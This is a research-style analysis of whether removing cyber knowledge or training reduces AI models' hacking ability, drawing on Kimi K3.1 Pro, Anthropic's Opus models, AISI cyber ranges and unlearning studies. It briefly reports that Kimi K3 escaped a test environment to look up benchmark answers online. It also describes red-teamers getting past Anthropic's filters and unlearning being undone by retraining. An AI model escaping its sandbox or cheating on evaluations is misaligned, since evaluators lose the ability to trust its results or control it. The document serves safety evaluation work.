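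| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5, networks | Map, known flaws and hints | 31.7% | 46.3% |

GPT-5.5 still failed at more than half of the tasks when given the fullest hints. In one network, the agents broke into a company wiki but didn't search it properly for passwords, so they missed the route to the next machine even though the information was on a machine they already controlled.

In these results, agents often fail when they lack information, so removing knowledge could in principle stop attacks. But they succeed more often when given the information, which public notices contain for many known flaws.

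However, the tests mostly withhold facts about a particular target, such as which page has a flaw. Even an intact model has to discover those facts for a new target. Unlearning is meant to remove more general knowledge, such as how a type of flaw works or what a tool does. This knowledge may be easier to look up, because textbooks and manuals explain it, but an agent also needs some of it to understand the notice about a particular flaw.

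### An illustration with five steps

A simple model shows how much depends on whether an agent can find the missing facts. Suppose an attack has five steps, each of which requires one fact and the skill to use it. Let $r$ be the chance that the model remembers the fact, $q$ the chance that the agent finds it if the model doesn't, and $p$ the chance that the agent completes the step once it has the fact. The chance of completing the whole attack is

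$$S = \big(p\,[\,r + (1-r)\,q\,]\big)^5.$$

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The agent is fairly skilled, with $p = 0.9$, and the removal lowers recall from 0.9 to 0.3.

| Chance of finding a missing fact | Success before removal | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|
| $q = 0$ | 35% | 0.1% |
| $q = 0.8$ | 53% | 28% |
| $q = 0.95$ | 58% | 49% |

Removing the facts almost eliminates successful attacks when the agent can't look anything up, but an agent with very good search keeps more than four-fifths of its success rate. Scores on a recall quiz would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 in all three cases.

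$q$ depends on the agent noticing that it lacks a fact, searching for the right thing, recognising the answer and understanding it. If the agent manages each step nine times in ten, $q$ is only about 0.66. But the model learned the removed facts mostly from public text, so most of them should be available online.

The illustration also assumes that the steps are independent, that the agent tries each one once and that searching uses no resources. Retries would raise all the success rates. The steps may not be independent, because an agent without internet access can't search at any of them. If search always worked in 80% of attacks and never worked in the rest, the average $q$ would still be 0.8, but the success rate after removal would be 47% instead of 28%, because all the search failures would fall in the same 20% of attacks.

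The most important assumption is that removal leaves skill, $p$, unchanged. If removal also lowers skill from 0.9 to 0.8, success with $q = 0.95$ falls from 49% to 27%, and at a skill of 0.7 it falls to 14%. In this example, a small loss of skill reduces success more than a large loss of facts, and better search can't compensate for the lost skill. But if that skill is general programming ability, the model also becomes worse at harmless work.

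### When looking things up doesn't help

Unlearning can be more useful when an agent can't search the web. The agent may be working inside an isolated network, or the company that hosts the model may block searches about hacking. This helps protect hosted models, especially if the company also filters documents that users paste in, as Shumailov and colleagues recommend. It matters less for open-weight models, because an attacker usually runs the agent on a computer with internet access and can download manuals and vulnerability notices in advance if the agent will have to work offline.

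Some attack techniques aren't published anywhere. A model trained only on public text wouldn't have read about them, and unlearning with a forget set of public text doesn't directly target them. But a model can acquire unpublished skills by practising attacks during reinforcement learning. If a developer leaves out that practice, there may be no manual that can replace it. Even if a search engine returns a description of a technique, the agent may still need many attempts to use it well.

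The strongest argument against search replacing the removed facts applies to methods such as RMU, which disrupt a model when cyber text appears in its prompt. Looking up a missing fact puts such text in the prompt, so it could also lower the agent's skill. Pan and Wang's MMLU results make this plausible.

However, Pan and Wang took their cyber questions from the quiz that RMU was designed to make models fail, and the models answered with single letters, not commands or code. An attacker with the weights could try to remove the disruption, as researchers have already done in tests that used quizzes. If the disruption does work in practice, it will affect defenders too. A system administrator who pastes in a vulnerability notice and asks how to fix the problem could get a useless answer.

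Developers can avoid this side effect, but only by giving up some of the protection. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports that leading unlearning methods often prevent a model from using removed information even when the prompt contains the correct answer. It proposes versions of these methods that preserve this ability while removing roughly as much knowledge. A model trained this way would be more useful to the administrator, but also to an attacker whose agent had found the same notice.

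## Moonshot's open model, trained with and without cyber data

Moonshot's October 2026 test results for Kimi K3.1 Pro give some idea of how much ability a model loses when its developer leaves out both text about attacks and practice at carrying them out. The version trained without security material failed about twice as often as the version trained with it, but still solved four-fifths of the tasks.

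### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot launched the previous model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested exploit development with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Its 41 tasks all involve recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The benchmark tracks how far a model gets, from reaching the flawed code and crashing the program to controlling what the program does next. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any instructions.

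K3 scored 32%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the leading US models but does not name them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists similar scores of 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 76.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The joint assessment also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table includes GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was the best open-weight model at hacking in June.

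| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3's 32% came entirely from the earlier stages, because it never achieved arbitrary code execution. It did better on the range than its average suggests, completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it was given a way in. The range had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

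The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so these gaps reflect differences in ability rather than refusals. In July, Moonshot's model would help with hacking but was not especially good at it.

### What Moonshot removed and kept

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes how the company turned K3 into K3.1 Pro through reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains", using substantially more computing power than it had used for reinforcement learning on K3.

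Moonshot left security material out of both mid-training and reinforcement learning, which stopped the model from reading about attacks or practising them. It kept the general coding tasks, which presumably still taught the model to read unfamiliar programs and work out why they fail.

Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack and that it picked up the ability from broad coding data. Moonshot may not have intended to teach hacking, but some of the reinforcement-learning tasks were about security. The company seems to have trained the model in security skills, perhaps for defensive reasons, and then stopped.

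The test removed cyber data from training instead of using unlearning, so it can't show how an unlearned model would do on the same tasks. It is evidence about whether removal reduces attacks, but the accounts of the test give no WMDP-Cyber scores for the two versions, so it can't show whether a lower score would have predicted the reduction.

### The exploit test

Moonshot's test, xdev-bench-hard, uses recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. According to Maier, the agent receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program it has to attack. The software's built-in protections against exploits stay switched on. The agent has three attempts at each task and succeeds only if it achieves arbitrary code execution.

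The test suits the question fairly well because it mostly measures skill at turning a flaw into a working exploit. The flaws are recent, so the model is less likely to have read about them in training, and the source code and hint supply the facts about each one. The test measures little of the rest of an attack, such as choosing a target or moving through a network, and because the agent gets a hint, it doesn't measure how well the agent finds flaws unaided.

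Constantin reports the scores for all three Moonshot models, along with Moonshot's figure for a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last column converts each score into a number of tasks solved, assuming there were 21 in total.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% | 19 |
| K3.1 Pro, security material removed (the released model) | 81.0% | 17 |
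| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |

xdev-bench-hard seems easier than ExploitBench. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 in ExploitBench. The hint and the three attempts may explain part of the difference, and Chrome's JavaScript engine may be harder to exploit than most of the programs in Moonshot's set. The released model's 81.0% doesn't mean that it can exploit four out of five flaws in any software.

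The scores are also reliable only if the agent has no access to published solutions. Constantin reports that in August, K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Researchers sometimes publish exploits for recently disclosed flaws, so an agent that got online could copy one. That would raise both versions' scores and hide some of the effect of removing the cyber data.

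### Two ways to read the gap

The removal looks more effective when measured by failures. The version with security material failed on 9.5% of tasks, and the released model failed on 19.0%. Because both models passed most tasks, the gap between them in percentage points couldn't be large, so the doubled failure rate may be the better guide to how much ability the released model lost.

Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap. Suppose all tasks are equally hard and a model has the same chance $p$ of success on every attempt. Its score is then

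$$S = 1 - (1-p)^3.$$

A score of 90.5% implies that $p$ is about 54%, and a score of 81.0% implies about 42%, so the difference on a single attempt would be about 12 points instead of 9.5. The difference would be larger in an attack that needs several exploits in a row. If the scores applied independently to each exploit, a chain of three would succeed 74% of the time with the first version and 53% with the released model.

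But an attacker often doesn't face those conditions and can retry on a private copy of the software, or switch to another flaw if one is too hard. Both options shrink the difference between two models that are already good.

Moonshot's removal of security material looks much less effective when one compares the released model with K3. The extra training raised the score by 57 points with the material and by 48 points without it. Leaving the material out therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase, so by this measure most of the new hacking ability did not depend on it.

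### The gap may be two tasks

Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain, because it may come from very few tasks. Maier, Constantin and AsiaOne all give percentages without a task count, but all four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21. If each score is the share of tasks solved, rounded to one decimal place, the only totals below 300 that fit all four are multiples of 21.

The figure of 21 tasks is an inference. The test could have had 42 or 63 tasks, and the reasoning wouldn't hold if Moonshot averaged its scores over repeated runs. But 21 is the smallest number that fits, and a small test wouldn't be surprising, since each task requires a recent flaw, a working copy of the software and a reliable way to check the result. ExploitBench, for comparison, has only 41 tasks.

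One version solved 19 of the 21 tasks and the other solved 17. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives a two-sided $p$-value of about 0.66. If the removal had made no difference, a gap of at least two tasks in either direction would still appear about two times in three. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of the removal runs from a loss of about 32 percentage points to a gain of about 13.

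Both versions presumably attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be better, but it still wouldn't show a clear difference. The strongest evidence it could give is that the released model failed two tasks that the other version solved and solved none that the other failed. If chance alone decided which version solved each of those two tasks, the same version would solve both half the time.

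Even with twice as many tasks (42) and the same percentages, the $p$-value would be about 0.35. By contrast, a difference from K3 as large as 7 against 17 would arise by chance less than once in 200 tests, even with only 21 tasks. So there is good evidence that the released model is far better than K3 at this test, but only weak evidence that the removal lowered its score.

The removal may still have had an effect. A test this small would usually miss a real loss of ten points, and less practice at security tasks would probably make a model somewhat worse at them. Moonshot could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the number of tasks and the result for each one. Outsiders can't easily resolve it themselves because Moonshot hasn't published the test, and they would also need access to the version trained with the security material to repeat the comparison.

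Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce models of slightly different ability. AsiaOne describes the comparison model only as "a similar version" without the risk-reduction measures. With one model of each kind, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the data rather than from ordinary variation between runs.

### Why so much ability survived

Moonshot attributes the released model's large lead over K3 to general coding and debugging skill. If that is correct, it supports the sceptics' argument that attacks depend heavily on ordinary programming skill.

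K3.1 Pro's coding improved much less than its hacking. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. That five-point gain seems too small to explain the 48-point gain in exploit development.

The contrast may arise because the exploit test gives no credit for an exploit that almost works. Suppose an exploit has five stages, roughly like those ExploitBench tracks, and the agent completes each with probability $s$. It then completes the whole exploit with probability $s^5$. The stage probabilities below are invented to match the reported scores.

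| Chance of completing each stage | Chance of completing the exploit |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 96% | 82% |
| 98% | 90% |

In this example, a moderate improvement at each stage turns a poor exploit developer into a good one. K3's July results fit this pattern, because it earned partial credit on ExploitBench without finishing any exploits. Such a model may need only somewhat better debugging to start finishing them. Removing the cyber data, by contrast, would correspond to a loss of about two points at each stage.

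Another possibility is that Moonshot's filter missed material that helps a model write exploits. Ordinary code repositories contain security fixes, bug reports and tests that reproduce crashes, and a coding task about a memory error can teach much of what an exploit task would. Whether such material counts as "security" or "general coding" depends partly on how the terms are defined. A stricter filter might have lowered the exploit score further, but it would also have removed more of the material that makes the model good at programming.

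K3 itself is a third possible source. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks could have taught the model to make better use of whatever security knowledge it had kept from pretraining, without adding to that knowledge. The 81.0% therefore does not estimate how well a model would attack if it had never read about hacking.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* hypothesizes that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) may explain K3's poor exploit results, because the training data would have held little offensive cyber material. K3 may therefore have had less of this knowledge than one would expect. If the hypothesis is right, general coding skill probably accounts for more of K3.1 Pro's improvement, since there was less hidden knowledge to draw out.

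A developer could separate these explanations by also filtering security material from pretraining, then repeating the same coding and reinforcement learning. If that model also scored around 80%, general skill would be the best explanation. This would be extremely expensive for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but a developer could try it first on a much smaller one.

It is also unclear whether the removal affected useful abilities. The released model is good at coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic command-line tasks, it scored 65.7%, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Maier and Constantin give no coding scores for the version that kept the security material, so the removal's effect on ordinary coding is unknown. They also don't compare the two versions on defensive work, where a loss of ability seems more likely.

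### The released model on AISI's cyber ranges

AISI later tested the released model on whole attacks, using three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 model, and neither completed the hardest range (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 8 December 2026). AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level.

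This result matters more to an attacker than the one on Moonshot's test. It is also a large change from July, when K3 trailed the leading US models by more than 11 steps on The Last Ones. The two results come from different ranges, so they don't measure the improvement exactly, but Moonshot's removal of cyber data did not keep K3.1 Pro from becoming a much more capable attacker than earlier open models.

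AISI tracks how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. In July, it found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. It cautioned that this result did not predict whether open models would repeat the larger jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made since. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that an open model has now made a similar jump. In December, AISI said the lag had "broadly held" since July, when it estimated a lag of four to seven months.

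The range results broadly agree with Moonshot's claim that its model trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. K3.1 Pro came out about four months after Mythos 5 and roughly matched it, and AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. But this lag doesn't show that removing the security material worked. GLM-5.2 had a similar lag in July, and the comparison with Mythos 5 covers only the released version of K3.1 Pro. The version that kept its security material might have matched a newer closed model, or it might have done no better on the ranges.

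### What the removal changes for an attacker

Moonshot's decision to remove the security material would make little difference to an attacker choosing among open models. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on xdev-bench-hard, below the version of K3.1 Pro trained with the material and above the version trained without it. The version trained with it would have been the best open model in that comparison. If the benchmark had 21 tasks, each version was only one task away from DeepSeek's model. The removal may have avoided a small advance in what attackers can download, but they can still download a model that is strong at developing exploits.

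Moonshot also did not report how the released model performs after retraining on security tasks. The model's size makes such retraining difficult. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each, which would require 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Retraining would need considerably more memory, so an attacker couldn't do it for the $36 that Wei and colleagues spent on a far smaller model.

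But an attacker who can afford the hardware may see no reason to retrain the model. On Moonshot's test, recovering all the ability lost by removing the cyber data would raise the score only from 81.0% to 90.5%, and the attacker might get a similar gain by letting the model attempt each task more times.

Other developers have tried to limit the risk differently. Anthropic has tried to reduce cyber ability in a model whose weights it keeps private, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. A delay doesn't reduce the model's abilities, but it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can run the model privately. Delaying K3.1 Pro's release by a few months might have protected defenders more than removing cyber data, which left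 the model able to solve four-fifths of the exploit tasks.

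## Anthropic's models with cyber training held back

Anthropic has held back cyber training from several models while their programming ability kept rising, and has tested each of them on practical attacks. Its results include no matched pair like Moonshot's two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they cover more models and more kinds of attack, so they are useful for examining whether attack ability can be kept low as models get better at programming.

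### Opus 4.7

When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it did not say how it had tried to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, or how well this had worked. It may have left out security tasks, used some form of unlearning, or penalised the model for successful attacks.

Programming ability clearly rose with Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* compares the models on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports the cyber results from the model's system card, the document Anthropic publishes about each model's abilities and risks.

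| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, partial exploits | 22.8% | 45.2% | – |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

In the Firefox test, an agent gets crashes that an earlier Claude model found in the browser's JavaScript engine and has to turn one into a working exploit. The test leaves out the sandbox that would normally contain such an attack. Anthropic runs the test 250 times per model, so the difference between 1.2% and 0.8% is one exploit (three versus two).

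The CyberGym result is what a successful reduction might look like, because coding improved by 11 points while the attack score did not change. The partial exploit results fit less well, because even Anthropic's later, lower figure for Opus 4.7 (35.2%) is well above the 22.8% for Opus 4.6. Whatever Anthropic did, Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at the early stages of exploit development.

A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gives a little more support. Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.4 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, 64.3% to 57.7%. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, below GPT-5.4's 52.4%. Opus 4.7 was therefore somewhat worse at attacks than its coding score would suggest. However, the two companies' models differ in many ways, so this could easily have happened without any deliberate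 reduction.

### Ability, refusals and filters

A model can fail a hands-on test because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because a separate filter blocks the request. Holding back cyber training is meant to change only the model's ability.

Anthropic's filters check a model's internal activations for signs of a prohibited or high-risk request. For Opus 5, a second model reviews flagged requests before any are blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, reports that the model reproduced 78.8% of the CyberGym flaws with the filters off and 1.0% with them on. Opus 4.7's score fell from 73.1% to 7.1%. Both models scored zero on the Firefox test with the filters on. The drops on CyberGym are many times larger than the gap between Moonshot's two versions.

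Filters are also hard to get past, at least for outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking the filters on Opus 5 and completed one of the sample tasks, using a prompt written specifically for that task. But filters don't reduce what the model can do. Anthropic lifts some of them for verified security professionals, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

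Anthropic (2026) measured refusals separately by giving several later models 61 harmful cyber requests in a coding tool, ten times each, without the extra filters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time and Claude Mythos 5.1 88.5%. At launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released, so a high refusal rate does not indicate low ability.

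The table shows which protections were active in the main tests. Its refusal entries rely on a general rule in both system cards that tests use the finished model unless Anthropic notes otherwise.

| Test | Model's own refusals | External filters |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic's cyber tests | On | Run both off and on |
| Opus 5, Anthropic's cyber tests | On | Off |
| Opus 5, AISI's cyber ranges | Not stated | Not stated |
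| Opus 5, Frontier-Bench coding test | On | On, with Opus 4.8 taking over blocked requests |
| 61 harmful requests | On | Off |

Refusals could therefore have lowered Opus 5's attack scores even with the filters off. Its results on ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws on which Kimi K3 did poorly, suggest that refusals had little effect. Anthropic ran the test with and without automatic prompts to keep trying whenever the model stopped early. Opus 5 reached an average of 10.14 of the 16 milestones with the prompts and 9.62 without them. If it had often refused to continue, the prompts would probably have raised its score more, unless it kept refusing after being told to go on.

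### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that it had "intentionally avoided training" both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. It had not mentioned this in the cyber section of Opus 4.8's system card. This is a form of data removal, but Anthropic apparently left out only training tasks. It doesn't describe filtering security material out of pretraining, so both models' pretraining data presumably included a good deal of text about hacking.

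Opus 4.8 was still better at attacks than Opus 4.7. With the filters off, it averaged 5.45 milestones on ExploitBench, up from 3.66, and its rate of full exploits in the Firefox test was 8.8%, up from 1.2%. The exception was OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's test of finding and exploiting flaws in 228 open-source projects. The agent gets one of about 830 starting points and no hint about where a flaw might be. Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three targets, while Opus 4.8 never got past the third-highest. This is one of the few results in which attack ability fell as general ability rose, but it depends on three targets.

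Opus 5 made a much larger jump. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives these results, all with the filters off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average milestones out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control of the program | 0 | 4 | 13 |
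| Firefox 147, at least partial exploits | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests multi-stage attacks on simulated networks with defensive monitoring that responds to the attacker. Anthropic used only nine of its challenges.

Anthropic also ran ExploitGym, which has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as approaching Mythos 5's performance when both had two hours per flaw. Unusually, each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

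Opus 5 also improved at programming. It more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on the coding test Frontier-Bench and beat every other model in Anthropic's comparison. The filters were on during that test, so if they blocked any tasks, the score may slightly understate what Opus 5 can do.

Attack ability and programming ability both rose a great deal between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, although Anthropic had avoided cyber training in both models.

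AISI tested whether an early checkpoint of Opus 5 could carry out whole attacks. The model completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On Doing Life, a newer range that adds basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that only Mythos Preview has completed.

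AISI concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has a way in. The ranges had no active defenders, and AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI tested a checkpoint that was not the released model, and the filter setting is unknown, so the 8 out of 10 result is evidence about ability but not about what an ordinary customer could do.

### Whether the held-back training explains the gap

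Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic frames this as a deliberate outcome. Anthropic itself says that it avoided cyber training and that Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 at exploitation, but it doesn't claim that avoiding the training caused the gap.

The gap may have other causes. Mythos 5 may be a larger model, or Anthropic may have put more effort into parts of its training that happen to help with exploits. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes part of the gap to the missing cyber training but, in a passage of the same post on Bubbles, also suspects that model size is key.

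For held-back training to explain the gap, the Mythos models must also have had cyber training that Opus 5 lacked. Anthropic describes no such training in the announcement of Opus 5 or in the cyber section of the model's system card, and the Mythos models may have gained their skill from general training instead.

Three models in Anthropic's ExploitBench results had no targeted cyber training, and their scores show how much general ability matters. Anthropic says that one of them, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, was not optimised for cyber tasks and that any skill it has probably comes from its general capabilities. Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits, Opus 4.8 produced 2 and Opus 5 produced 99. Something other than targeted cyber training must account for nearly all of that range, which is three times the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which produced 132.

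Still, the gap plausibly reflects training, at least partly. Opus 5 does not seem to be a weaker programmer overall than Mythos 5. On Anthropic's own research tasks, it made a piece of low-level code run 449 times as fast, compared with 431 times for Mythos 5. On the harder version of a task about speeding up model training, it achieved a 14-fold improvement, compared with 8-fold for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did better at writing a compiler, passing 85% of the complex tests to Opus 5's 81%. If the two models program about equally well, general programming skill can't fully explain why Opus 5 is much worse at exploits.

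A sceptic could answer that any slightly weaker model would show the same pattern. Two models often tie on the easy part of a test, because both solve nearly everything solvable there, and differ only on the hard part. In OSS-Fuzz, exploiting a flaw is harder than finding one.

That answer is less convincing when Opus 5 is compared with the older Mythos Preview. Opus 5 found something on 79.4% of the OSS-Fuzz targets and Mythos Preview on 76.7%, but Mythos Preview gained full control of 12 programs and Opus 5 of only 4. The Firefox test shows the same pattern. The last column below is the share of at least partly successful trials that ended in a full exploit.

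| Model | At least partial success, of 250 trials | Full exploits | Share finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 88 | 3 | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 217 | 177 | 82% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

Opus 5 and Mythos Preview made initial progress equally often, but Opus 5 completed the task less often. A model that was weaker overall should have done worse at both stages. The evidence isn't overwhelming, because a split at least as uneven as the 4 against 12 on OSS-Fuzz would happen by chance about one time in 13. There are more Firefox trials, but they may not be independent, since the agent can choose which crash to develop and might succeed repeatedly with the same few.

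This makes it fairly likely that Opus 5 has a specific weakness in finishing exploits, but it doesn't establish the cause. Lack of practice could explain the weakness, and so could a smaller model's difficulty in keeping track of many details over a long task.

### How much of exploit development is ordinary debugging

A programmer investigating a crash must work out what the program was doing, which assumption failed and what was in memory at the time. An attacker starts with the same questions, but then tries to control what the program does next instead of fixing the fault. That often means getting around protections that ordinary programmers rarely deal with, such as the random placement of data in memory.

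Anthropic's results roughly follow this division. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at the part that resembles debugging and fell short at the part that doesn't. (Anthropic also describes partial success in the Firefox test as finding flaws, but the agent starts from known crashes there. Partial credit in that test is for gaining some control over the program, which is already the start of an exploit.)

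A model without cyber training can still do the second part, though. Opus 5 finished exploits in more than half of the Firefox trials. On ExploitBench, the average number of milestones reached less than doubled from one model to the other, while the number of full exploits rose from 2 to 99. As with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a moderate improvement at each stage may have been enough to make full exploits common.

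AISI reached a similar view from its own tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, in the institute's view, attack ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of models getting better at programming and working autonomously, without developers explicitly training for it.

Holding back cyber training may mostly delay a model's ability to carry out attacks. Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had limited, averaged 9.90 milestones on ExploitBench in the Opus 4.8 system card. Opus 5 averaged 10.14 and went on general release in July, about three months after Mythos Preview was announced. The test settings changed slightly in between, but Opus 4.8's score moved only from 5.45 to 5.56, so the change probably explains little of Opus 5's result. Opus 5 was still behind Mythos Preview on the two tests where finishing an exploit counts most, so the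 delay there is longer.

The delay is more useful against some attacks than others. AISI builds its ranges around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an agent can get through much of a range without developing a difficult exploit. This may be why Opus 5 matched the Mythos models on The Last Ones despite being weaker at exploit development. That weakness does little to protect a company with poor security, but it matters more for well-maintained software, where an attacker has to turn a newly found flaw into a working exploit.

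The pattern is close to what defenders would want, since a model that finds flaws but struggles to exploit them is more useful for repairing software than for attacking it. Anthropic allows all users to search source code for flaws with Opus 5. But it uses filters to block exploit development and penetration testing by default. It designed them to catch nearly as many harmful requests as the filters on Fable 5, its most capable model on general release at the time. Anthropic evidently did not think that leaving out cyber training had made Opus 5 safe to offer without filters.

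## Direct tests of unlearned models and what would settle the question

The most direct test of unlearning would be to run the same model on the same attacks before and after unlearning and count the successes. A search of research papers and the web in late 2026 found no study that does this with capture-the-flag tasks, exploit development or a cyber range. The search was not exhaustive, and a company could have run such a test without publishing it.

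This gap is consistent with how researchers evaluate unlearning. In their review of the literature up to mid-2026, Shankar and colleagues describe evaluation as relying on four benchmarks, WMDP, TOFU, RWKU and MUSE, none of which tests whether a model can break into a system. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still judges its method by accuracy on the WMDP questions. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) does measure how often agents complete tasks after unlearning, but it aims for the opposite result, an agent that forgets one particular way of doing a task and still succeeds at it.

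### Removing a programming skill

The closest thing to a direct test uses Perl programming as a stand-in for hacking. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to make the open model Qwen3-8B unable to write Perl while preserving its ability to write Python and Bash. They ran every program the model wrote against automatic checks and gave credit only for code that worked. Writing Perl is harmless, but like exploit development, it is a skill that a factual quiz would measure poorly.

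Unlearning did reduce the model's practical skill. In one run, Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of the model and tested it on 33 problems, with four tries at each. The model's success rate was 94% before unlearning. It fell slowly to 46% over more than 360 training steps, then to 11% within the next six.

They also tracked the probability that the model gave to correct Perl solutions. Like a quiz score, this is a written measure, and it was a poor guide to whether the code ran. After the same fall in that probability, models treated with NPO had lost 8% to 15% of their Perl performance, while models treated with RepNoise, which pushes activations towards random noise, had lost 76% to 93%. Some of this difference may come from numerical precision, which varied between the experiments. Still, it is the best available sign that two models can look equally "unlearned" on a written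 measure but differ greatly in what they can do.

The removal also either damaged other languages or was easy to reverse. When Proud and Fram edited a single layer, all five runs reached a point where more than half of the Perl performance was gone, with little damage to Python or Bash. But training on eight examples restored at least half of the loss every time. When they edited all the layers, three of five runs damaged Bash too much before reaching the Perl target. After they added Bash to the retain set, all five new runs failed in the same way. They conclude that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today".

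It's unclear whether hacking would be easier or harder to remove than Perl. It might be harder because an exploit may be an ordinary Python script, while Perl has a distinctive syntax. But a model that knows Python already knows most of the ideas in Perl, and some attack techniques have no harmless equivalent, which could make them easier to remove. The Perl test also didn't involve a long chain of steps or web search.

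### UNCD-Cyber

The most detailed test aimed specifically at hacking is UNCD-Cyber, introduced in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025). Lang, Guo and colleagues built it because one overall score can hide what a model still knows. Its categories come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and its questions fall into 14 domains, such as reconnaissance, persistence (keeping access to a machine) and lateral movement (getting from one machine to the next).

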